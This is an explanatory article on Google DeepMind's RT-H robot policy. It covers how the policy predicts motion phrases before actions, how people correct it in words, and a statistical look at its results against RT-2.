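# RT-H: Google DeepMind's robot policy that predicts motions in words and can be corrected by people

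## Robot models before RT-H and the problem it addressed

RT-H (Robot Transformer with Action Hierarchies) is a machine-learning model that controls a robot arm. At each step, it first predicts a short phrase describing the arm's next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then uses that phrase, the robot's instruction and the camera image to predict the precise movement. A person can correct the robot as it works by replacing the phrase, and the model can later learn from the correction. The paper, *RT-H*, has nine authors from Google DeepMind and Stanford University: Suneel Belkhale (the first author), Yevgen Chebotar, Tianli Ding, Debidatta Dwibedi, Dorsa Sadigh, Pierre Sermanet, Jonathan Tompson, Quan Vuong and Ted Xiao. They released it as a preprint in March 2024, revised it in June, and presented it in July at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Delft.

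### Imitation learning and RT-2

RT-H belongs to a family of robot models that learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task, and the recording of camera images and arm movements becomes a demonstration. Many demonstrations are used to train a policy, a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's next action. Training adjusts the policy until its output matches what the person did at the same moment in the recording. This method requires many demonstrations, but nobody has to write rules for tasks such as grasping a can.

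RT-1, a Google robot model from 2022, learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes of more than 700 tasks, according to *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023). Thirteen robots gathered the data over 17 months in an office kitchen, and the successor model, RT-2, reused it.

RT-H builds directly on RT-2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2023. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started from vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. These models learn from enormous amounts of web material and can already name objects, read signs and answer questions about a picture. RT-2 treats robot control as one more kind of question. The prompt is a question about what action the robot should take to carry out a given task, and the model answers with a string of whole numbers that a program turns back into movement. A vision-language model trained further in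 this way is called a vision-language-action model.

RT-2 represents each step of a robot's movement as a series of numbers. An action consists of a small change in the hand's position along three axes, a small rotation about three axes, and a setting for how far the gripper opens or closes. Each of these seven quantities can take any value within a range, so the designers divided each range into 256 equal bins and recorded only the bin number. An eighth slot, at the front, holds a flag for ending the episode.

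Suppose, for illustration, that the range for forward movement runs from −10 cm to +10 cm. Each bin is then 20/256 of a centimetre wide, a little under a millimetre. A forward movement of 3 cm lies 13 cm above the bottom of the range, and 13 divided by the bin width is 166.4, so the movement falls in bin 166 (counting from 0). When the model outputs 166, the robot moves forward by about 3 cm. A complete action that Brohan and colleagues print looks like this:

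| End flag | Position x | Position y | Position z | Rotation x | Rotation y | Rotation z | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 124 | 136 | 121 | 158 | 111 | 255 |

If zero sits in the middle of each range, this is a hand that barely changes position, turns somewhat about one axis, and has its gripper at one end of the scale. (The paper's other sample string, which *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) repeats, has only seven numbers, one too few for the format.)

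A language model reads and writes tokens, the units into which it breaks text. PaLI-X, one of the two models behind RT-2, already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the bin numbers needed no new tokens. PaLM-E, the other model, did not, so the team overwrote its 256 least used tokens to represent the bins. During robot control, the software restricts the model to valid action tokens because the arm cannot execute other text.

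RT-2 was trained on a mix of robot demonstrations and the original web data. Brohan and colleagues found that this mixture coped better with new objects and surroundings than training on robot data alone. They attributed the improvement to the model keeping what it had learned from the web. In unfamiliar scenarios, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for RT-1, according to Google DeepMind's *RT-2* announcement. It could also follow instructions such as moving an apple to a particular numeral, although no demonstration had involved numerals. The largest version has 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran on remote servers and produced between one and three actions per second.

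Web data taught RT-2 more about objects and words, but no new ways of moving. Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that its physical skills were still limited to those in the robot demonstrations it was trained on. Collecting demonstrations took thirteen robots and 17 months, so it was important how much a model could learn from each one.

### Why varied tasks share little data

RT-2 is a flat model, which means it goes from task to action with no step in between. It receives the task in words, and similar wording helps it apply what it has learned from one task to another. "Pick coke can" and "pick an apple" have the same verb and describe nearly the same job, so a demonstration of one helps the model learn the other.

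The instructions "pick coke can" and "pour cup" have almost nothing in common as text. Yet in both cases the arm moves towards an object, comes down to the right height and lines up for a grasp in much the same way before the gripper closes. The project page for *RT-H* gives another such pair, picking up an apple and knocking over a bottle. Both begin with a reach, but a model couldn't learn that from the wording. Belkhale and colleagues argue that as a dataset takes in more varied tasks, sharing data between them gets harder, and a model needs substantially more demonstrations to learn how each instruction maps to movement.

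A flat model such as RT-2 might find the pattern two tasks share without help if it were big enough and had enough data, because reaching towards two different objects produces similar camera images and similar action numbers. "RT-H: Action Hierarchies Using Language" claims that a model will find the pattern sooner if training names it. "Move arm forward" correctly describes the first second of both reaches, and a model that has to predict the phrase before the action has to treat those moments as alike. The main evidence that this helps is RT-H's higher success rate than RT-2 in the paper's tests.

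Brohan and colleagues briefly trained a variant of RT-2 to write a plan in words before outputting an action. Given the instruction "I'm hungry", it wrote a plan to pick the chocolate bar, then output the action as eight integers. The team observed informally that this helped with indirect requests. But the plan only restated the task in plainer terms, naming the object to pick. The model still had to go from "pick" to the eight integers without describing the motion in between.

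### Planners work one level higher

The same goes for a better-known use of language in robotics, the planner, which is easy to confuse with RT-H because it also puts words between a person's request and the robot's movements. The standard example is SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). A person gives a kitchen robot a long or vague instruction, such as a request for help with a spilled drink. A language model on its own might suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot can't operate one. SayCan therefore restricts the language model to a list of skills the robot has already learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge".

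For every skill on the list, SayCan computes two probabilities. The language model estimates how likely the skill's description is as the next step towards the instruction. A separate model, called a value function, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's present situation. SayCan multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product. In an invented example where no sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, giving 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.5 and 0.8, giving 0.40, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The system then adds the chosen skill to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest. Ahn and colleagues tested this on 101 instructions in a real kitchen and found that weighing feasibility nearly doubled performance compared with versions that ignored it.

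SayCan's planner turns a request like "bring me a coke can" into tasks like "pick up the coke can", but it doesn't determine the movements within each task. Each task goes to a policy that maps its description straight to movement, as a flat model does, so sharing data between differently worded tasks remains just as difficult. RT-H instead turns the task into motions like "move arm forward", and each motion into an action. The two could work together in one robot, with the planner choosing tasks and RT-H carrying them out.

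A second difference is that SayCan's language model works from text alone, and the camera's view enters only through the value functions. This works well enough for deciding that a sponge comes before wiping, but not for deciding whether the arm should now go left or down, which depends on where things are at that instant. RT-H needs a model that uses the image to choose the phrase, and RT-2 could already take images as input.

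### Correcting a robot by labelling or taking over

More demonstrations are one remedy when a policy fails. The other is to correct it, and here too the older methods are expensive.

Correction matters in imitation learning because small errors compound. A policy trains on situations that a competent person got into. Once it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantified this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert would meet. If errors did not affect later steps, a run of T steps would contain about εT of them. In the worst case, the expected number grows as εT², because one early error can cause errors at every later step. With one error per thousand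 steps and a run of 100 steps, the expected number is 0.1 in the first case and as many as 10 in the second.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the policy on the bad situations it gets into. The first policy copies ordinary demonstrations. Then the policy runs, and an expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. These labels are added to the earlier data, a new policy trains on all the data, and the loop repeats. Ross and colleagues prove that enough rounds will yield a policy whose expected errors grow only in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from any one mistake within a few steps. They tested DAgger on a racing video game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert.

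The problem on a robot arm is labelling. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a single 30-second run at 20 actions per second leaves 600 situations to label. For each one, a person has to guess the exact displacement and rotation of the robot's hand without moving anything. People are bad at this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that humans steer by feedback and give worse commands when those commands have no effect or take effect only now and then.

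Kelly's group therefore let the policy run until a person judged that it was heading into trouble. The person then took over, brought it back to safety, and returned control. Only these recoveries became new training data. In the group's driving experiments, this method led to fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road than DAgger. It also made the supervisor responsible for safety, and the group warned against using it where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

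Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), from Mandlekar and colleagues, extends human takeover to robot arms. RT-H later compared its own corrections with this method. The operator controls the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, by watching a video stream, holding down a button on a smartphone to take over, and moving the phone to move the arm. People tend to step in at bottlenecks, the few moments when a task requires precision, such as sliding a coffee pod into its slot. IWR therefore gives more weight to data from interventions. It keeps one pool of data from the human's interventions and another from the robot's own control, and draws equally from both in training. If the robot's pool is nine times the size of the human's, each human sample counts nine times as much as each robot sample. Training still includes the robot's own data to keep the new policy close to the old one,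 because straying too far would introduce new mistakes.

With three operators on the coffee task, success rose from 52.0% for the starting policy to 87.5% with IWR. Discarding the robot's own data gave 69.6%, and using the same amount of human data for full demonstrations gave 64.9%. These results support the idea that corrections help more than extra demonstrations. However, the tests were in simulation, and the policy received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images, so the task would be harder in a real kitchen.

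Taking over the robot also requires skill. The operator must control three directions of movement, three of rotation and a gripper, often when the task leaves the least room for error. This needs equipment, practice and unbroken attention. The correction is recorded as a dense stream of numbers, from which the policy has to learn what the person was trying to fix. Often the problem was simple, such as the arm being too low.

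Correcting a robot in words can save the operator effort, and several research groups had tried it before RT-H. Some of their systems responded only to a fixed set of phrases, so an operator could not ask for a movement that no phrase covered. Others allowed freer wording but had to learn what corrections meant from large datasets of them, so the effort saved on corrections went into collecting data. To avoid collecting this extra data, a method would have to learn the link between words and movement from existing robot demonstrations.

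## How RT-H predicts motions in words, turns them into actions and takes corrections

RT-H learns what motion phrases mean from ordinary robot demonstrations, without a separate dataset of corrections. Those demonstrations don't include descriptions of the robot's movements, so the team had to label every time step of 100,000 recordings with a phrase before training.

### Turning recorded movement into phrases

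Human labellers did this badly. Belkhale and colleagues found that people worded the same motion inconsistently, misplaced the moment when one motion gives way to the next, and sometimes got the direction wrong because of the camera angle. The team also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images, but couldn't get reasonable phrases from it. They suspect that such models had a weak grasp of what "left" or "forward" means for a robot. (GPT-4V dates from 2023, so current models may well do better.)

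In the method the researchers settled on, a program turns the movements recorded by the robot's own sensors into words, without using the images. The program works with nine numbers per time step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, two for movement of the robot's base and one for the gripper. Each number corresponds to a pair of opposite directions, such as up and down. The program drops movements below a threshold and joins the rest into a phrase, largest first.

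Here is one time step with invented numbers, on a scale from −1 to 1 and with a threshold of 0.10:

| Movement | Value | Contribution to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Arm forward (+) or backward (−) | +0.62 | "move arm forward" |
| Arm left (+) or right (−) | +0.05 | none |
| Arm up (+) or down (−) | −0.08 | none |
| Three rotations of the hand | +0.04, −0.03, +0.02 | none |
| Two movements of the base | 0.00, 0.00 | none |
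| Gripper closing (+) or opening (−) | +0.31 | "close gripper" |

Two movements pass the threshold, and 0.62 is larger than 0.31, so the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". The label omits the slight downward movement of 0.08, but the recorded action still includes it. A model that learns to produce the action from the label therefore has to get the downward movement from the image and the task.

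This procedure yields more than 2,500 different phrases with no human labelling, though Belkhale and colleagues mention in passing that only about 256 are in active use. They used the same settings for all their data, so the developer has to design the procedure only once.

The RT-H paper doesn't give its threshold for ignoring small movements. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the procedure to a different robot arm and published the details in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their program compares the robot's state with its state four steps later and ignores any change below 0.03. The labels cover six axes and no base movement. Each axis can move one way, the other way or not at all, which allows 3⁶ = 729 labels. As in RT-H, only a small part of the possible vocabulary is used often. Just 54 labels each cover more than 0.1% of the data, and "stop" alone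 covers 26.9%.

### One model, two queries

RT-H splits the control of the robot into two predictions. In the paper's notation:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) × π_l(a | o, g, z)

Here o is the observation (the camera image), g is the task in words, z is the language motion (a phrase) and a is the action. Each π is a policy, written as a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The high-level policy, π_h, is the probability of a phrase given the image and the task. The low-level policy, π_l, is the probability of an action given the image, the task and the phrase. Their product is the probability of that phrase and that action together. For example, if "move arm forward" had probability 0.8 and an action had probability 0.5 given that phrase, the pair would have probability 0.4.

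RT-H differs from a flat model because its training data contain a correct phrase for every step, and because a person can replace the phrase it predicts before it predicts the action. The equation alone doesn't distinguish the two models, since any joint probability can be split this way.

A single model makes both predictions. It is the 55-billion-parameter version of PaLI-X that also underlies the largest RT-2. Where RT-2 has one prompt, which asks for the action, RT-H has two:

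- The language motion query is "What skill should the robot do to [task]?" The model answers with a phrase.
- The action query is "What action should the robot do to [task], with current skill: [motion]?" The model answers with a string of bin numbers in the same format as RT-2's.

The model receives the camera image with both the language motion query and the action query. For the task "close pistachio jar", it might answer the language motion query with "rotate arm right", which the software then inserts into the action query.

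Training starts from a PaLI-X model already trained on web data. The model is then trained further in batches of 1,024 examples. On average, half the examples in a batch come from the same web data, a quarter are language motion queries and a quarter are action queries. The web data serve the same purpose as in RT-2. Both kinds of query use the same parameters, so both can benefit from what the model learned from the web. The image encoder stays fixed during this stage.

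Belkhale and colleagues also built a variant, RT-H-Joint, that uses a single query: "What skill and action should the robot do to [task]?" The model answers with the phrase and then the action. The action still depends on the phrase, because a language model produces each token based on the ones before it.

RT-H and RT-H-Joint differ in where the phrase enters the model. PaLI-X has an encoder, which processes the image and the whole prompt, and a decoder, which generates the answer token by token. In RT-H the phrase is part of the second prompt, so the encoder processes it together with the image, whereas in RT-H-Joint it exists only in the decoder, as the start of an answer. The team expected the two designs to perform about equally well and used RT-H-Joint mainly to check whether the benefit of phrases depends on asking the model two separate questions.

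### The same phrase produces different movements

The action query takes in the image and the task along with the phrase, so the same phrase can produce different movements. Belkhale and colleagues also tried using a fixed routine for each phrase, so that "move arm forward" would always move the arm forward by the same amount. They found this impractical because, for many phrases, no single routine was both safe and efficient across tasks that need precision.

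In runs on the real robot, RT-H turns the same phrase into different actions depending on the task. When the robot is pulling a napkin from a dispenser, "move arm forward" moves the arm forward and towards the dispenser, with a slight tilt that makes the napkin easier to grasp. When it is putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser, the command produces a slightly downward path and a turn of the gripper, which keeps it from hitting the dispenser. "Move arm left" can mean carrying an oatmeal packet to a point exactly above a bowl, or fitting a lid onto a jar.

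The paper also measures how much the actions under one phrase vary. These are two of its fourteen phrases, with the average for each part of the action and the standard deviation in brackets:

| Part of the action | "move arm forward" | "move arm left" |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 7.7 (6.2) | −0.4 (3.2) |
| Left | −0.5 (3.3) | 8.2 (6.3) |
| Up | −1.4 (3.2) | −2.1 (3.4) |
| Rotation x | 3.4 (10.9) | 6.1 (12.0) |
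| Rotation y | −1.1 (8.9) | 2.5 (7.7) |
| Rotation z | −4.0 (10.3) | 7.9 (11.5) |
| Gripper | 1.0 (3.3) | 1.0 (2.1) |

Positions and rotations are on different scales, so the 7.7 for forward movement can't be compared with the 7.9 for rotation about z. Forward movement averages 7.7 with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of "move arm forward" steps fall between 1.5 and 13.9, a ninefold range in how far the arm moves in one step. The sideways and vertical movements average close to zero but also vary.

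However, these figures describe the demonstrations, not the model's output. Belkhale and colleagues computed them from recordings they had held back from training, using phrases from the labelling program. They show that people moved the robot in many ways under the same label, so a fixed routine for each label would lose a lot of that variation. Some of the variation presumably reflects operators' different habits rather than the scene. The evidence that the trained model adapts its movement to the scene comes from the examples on the robot, which are persuasive but few.

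A later system with a different model and robot arm behaves similarly. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on several kinds of command, including motion phrases. When given the command "move left", their robot moved left towards an object instead of simply going left. They attribute this to the policy keeping to movements that were reasonable in its training data.

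### Predicting the phrase one step ahead

RT-H queries its model twice in sequence for each action, which takes twice as long as querying it once. The largest RT-2 model managed only one to three actions per second. If each of RT-H's queries took as long as one of RT-2's, the robot would manage only 0.5 to 1.5.

Belkhale and colleagues addressed this with a method they call asynchronous querying. They trained the language motion query to predict the phrase for the next time step instead of the current one. At step 10, for example, the model uses the new image and the phrase it predicted at step 9 to produce the action. At the same time, it uses the new image to predict the phrase for step 11. Neither computation has to wait for the other, so the server can run both as one batch, and the delay is nearly the same as RT-2's.

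The researchers considered a simpler alternative, predicting a new phrase only once every few steps and reusing it in between. With a new phrase every four steps, the model would average 1.25 queries per step instead of two. But a phrase often needs to change at a precise moment, such as when the gripper reaches the object and should close, and a fixed schedule could miss that moment.

Asynchronous querying also has a drawback, because the phrase is always based on an image that is one step old, or between a third of a second and a second at RT-2's speed. The action query uses the latest image, which should reduce the effect. The team couldn't easily measure the loss on the robot because the sequential version was too slow to test properly. They point instead to recorded data, on which asynchronous RT-H predicted actions slightly more accurately than RT-H-Joint, which produces its phrase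 and action from the same image. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the two versions also differ in their prompts and in where the phrase enters the model.

### Correcting the robot while it works

The phrase that the action query needs can come from outside the model. The labelling program supplies it during training, and a person can supply it during a run, which makes live correction simple. As in Mandlekar and colleagues' system, the operator watches the robot and decides when to step in, but here the operator needs only a keyboard.

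The operator presses a key to enter correction mode, then types a phrase or uses a hotkey for a common one. (Speech through a microphone would also work.) The software replaces the predicted phrase in the action query with the operator's. The model then produces the action as usual, from the phrase, the task and the current image. At regular intervals, the software prompts the operator to enter a new phrase, keep the same one or hand control back to the model. It can also display the model's latest predicted phrase, so the operator can see what the robot is about to do before choosing a correction.

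The project page by Belkhale and colleagues gives two examples. In one, the robot has to open a jar, but its arm is too low to grasp the lid, so the operator tells it to move the arm up before it hits the jar. In the other, the robot has to pull a bowl out from under a cereal dispenser but stops too far away to grasp it, so the operator has it move further forward first. In both cases the operator supplies only the direction, and the model works out the distance, the angle of the hand and the other details that a person would have to control during teleoperation.

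People can also ask for motions that are unusual for the task, which a robot often needs to recover from a mistake. In the napkin task, the robot successfully pulled the napkin out when told to move "right and down" in one run and "up and backward" in another. It also moved its arm away from the jar when told to, although demonstrations of closing a jar rarely include that motion.

The phrases used as training labels describe directions, rotations and the gripper, but not speed or distance, so the model had no examples of how "slowly" should change an action. If the model overshoots the bowl in response to "move arm left", the operator can only try another phrase. Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that correction can then become slower than teleoperation. They found this to be rare on tasks similar to those in the training data and more likely the more a task differs from them.

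### Training on the corrections

A correction helps only in the run where it happens, unless the model learns from it. So the team saved the phrases that operators entered, along with the task and the camera images at those moments, and kept only episodes that ended in success. A saved example might pair the phrase "move arm up" with the task "open pistachio jar" and an image of the arm too low beside the jar.

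Only the language motion query trains on these examples, because the action query already produced movements that completed the task when given the right phrase. The mistake was in the choice of phrase, so the model has to relearn that choice, which is much less to learn than a corrected stream of actions.

Another reason to leave the actions out is that the model itself generates them during a correction in words, and they may be clumsy even when the run succeeds. Training on them would teach the model to imitate its own output instead of a skilled person's. Belkhale and colleagues trained a version on these actions and saw this happen on the jar-closing task. The actions during corrections were sometimes very small, for instance just after the robot had grasped the lid, and the retrained model began to produce almost no movement at those points.

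Since one set of parameters serves both queries, training on new phrases could still disturb the actions. To prevent this, the team mixed the corrections with all the earlier data:

| Training examples | Share |
|---|---|
| Original web data | 50% |
| Demonstrations, language motion query | 23% |
| Demonstrations, action query | 23% |
| Corrections, language motion query | 4% |

The 4% looks small, but there are about 300 times as many demonstration examples as corrections. For every correction, then, 300 demonstration examples share the 23% that goes to the language motion query, which gives each of them about 0.077%. The correction has 4% to itself. Dividing 4 by 0.077 gives 52, close to the factor of 50 that the team aimed for. (Each demonstration example also appears in the action query. If both appearances count, the factor is about 26.)

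This gives corrections less weight than Mandlekar and colleagues did. They drew equally from corrections and demonstrations, so with 300 demonstration examples for every correction, each correction would count 300 times as much as a demonstration example. A model trained that way might repeat the few corrected phrases in situations where they don't belong. Belkhale and colleagues report that with the lighter weighting, prediction error on other parts of their data stayed stable.

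The team also conjectures that a few corrections might be enough because the phrase a person enters may already be among the model's likely answers, in which case training only has to move it up the list. When they looked at the model's three most likely phrases instead of just the top one, the alternatives were often sensible too. In one image from the jar-opening task, quite different motions were all reasonable next steps. The conjecture is plausible, but it rests on four images, and the team didn't check whether the corrections they collected were already among the model's likely phrases.

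### How detailed a phrase should be

The level of detail in the phrases affects how hard each step is. The labels could be finer, such as "move arm forward slowly", or coarser, such as "reach the object". A finer phrase makes the action query easier to answer because it narrows down the action, but the phrase itself is harder to predict because the model has to choose among more possibilities. Coarser phrases are easier to predict but make the action query harder.

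An intermediate phrase is useful only if it makes both the language motion query and the action query easier than predicting the action directly, as RT-2 does. If the phrase specified every number in the action, the language motion query would be as hard as RT-2's problem, and if it only repeated the task, the action query would be just as hard.

Belkhale and colleagues argue that their phrases strike a good balance between fine and coarse wording and are easy to produce. Phrases that mention objects, like "grasp the object handle", would probably require human labels or reliable software for finding and tracking objects. But they didn't train versions with finer or coarser wording, and they leave the best level of detail to future work.

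Chen and colleagues later tested part of this question with a policy that accepts whole tasks, smaller subtasks, motion phrases, pixel coordinates that mark a path or an object, and combinations of these. A person steered the robot while restricted to one style of command at a time, with at least two seconds between commands. Motion phrases were the most effective single style overall and did especially well on tasks that involve spatial relations. Coordinates worked better with unfamiliar objects, because the robot could reach for a marked spot even if it didn't recognise the object's name. When every style was available, the person succeeded nearly every time.

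That experiment compared ways of steering a trained policy, and a style that suits a human operator may not be the best intermediate step for a model to learn from. Motion phrases seem to be a good default, at least for steering, and their main weakness is telling the robot which object to go for.

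## Results compared with RT-2

Nearly all the evidence on how well RT-H works comes from one set of robot experiments, which Belkhale and colleagues published in 2024. They trained RT-H and RT-2 from the same vision-language model on the same demonstrations, then tested both on the same eight tasks. RT-H succeeded in 40% of its trials and RT-2 in 25%.

### Eight hard tasks

The training set has 100,000 demonstrations. About 70,000 come from the older kitchen data used to train RT-1 and RT-2, which covers six kinds of task, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. The team added 30,000 demonstrations of 24 more kinds, including scooping snacks from a jar and squeezing honey into a bowl. The old kinds of task have nearly 12,000 demonstrations each on average and the new ones have 1,250, though some of the new ones have far more than others.

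For the test, the team picked eight of the hardest tasks:

- turning a bowl upright
- opening a pistachio jar
- closing a pistachio jar
- moving a bowl away from a cereal dispenser
- putting a bowl under the dispenser
- placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl
- grabbing a scooper from a basket
- pulling a napkin from a dispenser

All eight tasks come from the new part of the data, which has fewer demonstrations per task, so a policy should gain most there from movements that other tasks share. The choice suits the hypothesis, but it means the scores measure performance on hard tasks and are little guide to performance on the rest of the dataset.

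Each model made 80 attempts, ten per task. RT-H succeeded in 32 (40%) and RT-2 in 20 (25%). Belkhale and colleagues write that RT-H outperforms RT-2 "by 15%", meaning 15 percentage points. Relative to RT-2's score, the improvement is 60%.

RT-H did better than RT-2 on six of the eight tasks. It succeeded at least once on six tasks, while RT-2 did so on four. These must be the same six tasks, because RT-H could only beat RT-2 where it succeeded at least once. On each of the other two, RT-H failed all ten times, and RT-2 did at least as well.

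The team also recorded how far each attempt got, and RT-H was ahead on seven tasks by this measure. In the task of turning a bowl upright, RT-H picked up the bowl in half of its attempts, compared with a fifth for RT-2, but then had trouble rotating it. On the jar tasks, RT-2 rarely did anything useful, while RT-H got much further but seldom finished. Both models did very well with the napkin.

RT-H achieved this with half as many action examples as RT-2 over the same number of training batches. It takes the share of training that RT-2 devotes to actions and splits it evenly between phrases and actions.

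### How firm the 15-point gap is

Eighty trials is a small sample. The June 2024 revision of the RT-H paper added 95% Wilson intervals to its charts, a standard way to show the range of true success rates compatible with an observed score. The interval is 30% to 51% for 32 successes in 80 trials, and 17% to 35% for 20 successes. These intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so testing the difference directly is better.

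Suppose both models had the same true success rate. The best estimate of it would be 52 successes in 160 trials, or 0.325. The difference between two scores of 80 trials each would then have a standard error of

√(0.325 × 0.675 × 2/80) = 0.074

The observed gap of 15 percentage points is about two standard errors (z = 2.03). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, just below the usual 5% limit. A more cautious test, which accounts for successes being whole numbers, gives z = 1.86 and a probability of about 6%, just above the limit. RT-H is probably the better model on these tasks, but the size of its lead is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 29 points.

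According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it takes about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% success rates at the 5% significance level. The same calculation for 25% and 40% gives about 152 trials per policy, nearly twice the 80 that the team ran. With 80, a real gap of this size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

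The formula also assumes that every trial is independent, and these were not. Ten attempts at one task share the same objects and the same weaknesses of the model. *Physical AI* lists further links between trials, such as a shared setup or operator. This matters most for the question of whether RT-H would also win on other hard tasks, because for that purpose the sample is closer to eight than to 80. If each task were a coin toss, one model would win at least six of eight about 14% of the time. (If the remaining two tasks were ties and dropped out, the chance of winning all six would be under 2%.)

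Results for a single task are even less certain. With ten trials and a success rate near one half, the 95% interval is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark.

Samples of this size were normal for the field, because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real-world trials per task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy was running. By that standard, comparing RT-H and RT-2 on eight tasks would have taken 800 trials instead of 160. The Toyota team saw a "significant risk that many robotics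 papers are measuring statistical noise".

Belkhale and colleagues call their trials controlled but don't mention blinding. They tested one saved version of each model, the one with the lowest prediction error on held-back data, so the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. Repeating the training several times would have been very expensive with a 55-billion-parameter model.

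### Do the phrases have to be in words?

The team also tested versions of RT-H with one part of the design changed, known as ablations, on the same eight tasks.

RT-H-Joint, which outputs the phrase and the action in a single query, did about as well as RT-H and succeeded at least once on every task. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on querying the model twice.

A version called RT-H-OneHot, which used the same categories of motion as RT-H but replaced the phrases with numbers, did much worse than RT-H. The team numbered the phrases from most to least common and trained the model to predict the number. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so what a model learns about one can help with the other, but that overlap is lost when each phrase becomes a number.

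RT-H-Cluster also used numbers, but a standard algorithm, k-means, created its categories by sorting the recorded actions into 256 groups of similar movements, about as many as there are phrases in active use. This version did only slightly worse than RT-H on average and better on the two jar tasks. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the groups describe movement more finely than the phrases do, which helps with precise work, but are harder to predict across varied data because they lack words.

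"RT-H: Action Hierarchies Using Language" concludes from the code-number version that the structure of language greatly improves prediction. But the cluster version also contains no words, and it performed nearly as well as RT-H. The code-number version probably did worse because numbering the phrases split the data into more than 2,500 unrelated categories, many with few examples. Words reduce this problem by linking similar categories, and clustering avoids it by creating fewer categories. Words therefore seem useful but replaceable when the robot works alone. They matter much more for correction, because people would not remember which of 256 cluster numbers raises the arm.

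*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) argues that intermediate reasoning helps a robot model because it has structure, whether or not it is in language, and proposes doing it in the model's internal numbers. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) argues that language is poorly suited to expressing the precise geometry that actions need. RT-H-Cluster's better scores on the jar tasks fit that view, although each task had only ten trials. Eighty trials are also too few to rank RT-H, RT-H-Joint and RT-H-Cluster against one another. At these success rates, two scores must differ by about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

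### Errors on recorded data

The team also tested the models without a robot. They gave each model images from demonstrations held back from training and compared its predicted actions with what the person did. They measured the mean squared error, which averages the squares of the differences and so gives large errors extra weight.

| Training data | Test data | RT-2 | RT-H-Joint | RT-H | RT-H given the true phrase |
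|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older kitchen set | Older kitchen set | 30.2 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Both sets | New, more varied set | 27.7 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 17.8 |

RT-H's error is 18% lower than RT-2's on the kitchen data and 15% lower on the new data, which Belkhale and colleagues round to "roughly 20%". These figures don't depend on a small number of robot trials, and they also favor RT-H, so its higher success rates on the robot are less likely to be due to luck.

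These results lend less support to the explanation for RT-H's lead over RT-2, which is that phrases help because they let very different tasks share data. If that is right, the advantage should grow as the tasks become more varied, but it is slightly smaller on the varied set. The comparison is rough because the two rows use different test data.

For the last column, the action query was given the phrase that the labelling program had assigned to that moment instead of the model's own prediction. With the right phrase, the error on the kitchen data falls by about a quarter, from 24.9 to 17.9. The drop on the new data is similar.

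The table shows that the phrase carries a lot of information about the action, but not which of the two queries makes the robot fail, so it doesn't establish that wrong phrases cause a quarter of the failures. The program derives the phrase from the recorded action, so giving the model that phrase reveals part of the answer. Suppose the arm could sensibly go left or down first, and the person in the recording went left. A model that chooses "down" gets a large error for a good choice, and the true phrase removes that error. Much of the remaining error may be equally harmless, for example because one operator moved faster than another.

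### New surroundings, objects and tasks

For most of the tests in unfamiliar conditions, the team used models trained only on the older kitchen set. They first ran the kitchen tasks in a different building, with new lighting, backgrounds and floors. RT-H and RT-H-Joint beat RT-2 there by 8 to 12 points on average, according to the project page by Belkhale and colleagues. The lead was largest on the hardest tasks, which were placing objects upright and opening or closing drawers.

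They then tried objects that the models had never seen in robot training, including pears, coconut water and Oreos:

| Task | RT-2 | RT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the object | 60% | 70% |
| Move the object near another | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 65% |

This test covered 50 scenarios. If each model ran once in all 50, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about three times in ten, so the result is weak evidence on its own. The number of different objects also matters, because repeated attempts with a pear reveal little about how a model would handle another object, such as coconut water. Still, RT-H outperformed RT-2 by similar amounts in the new building and with the new objects.

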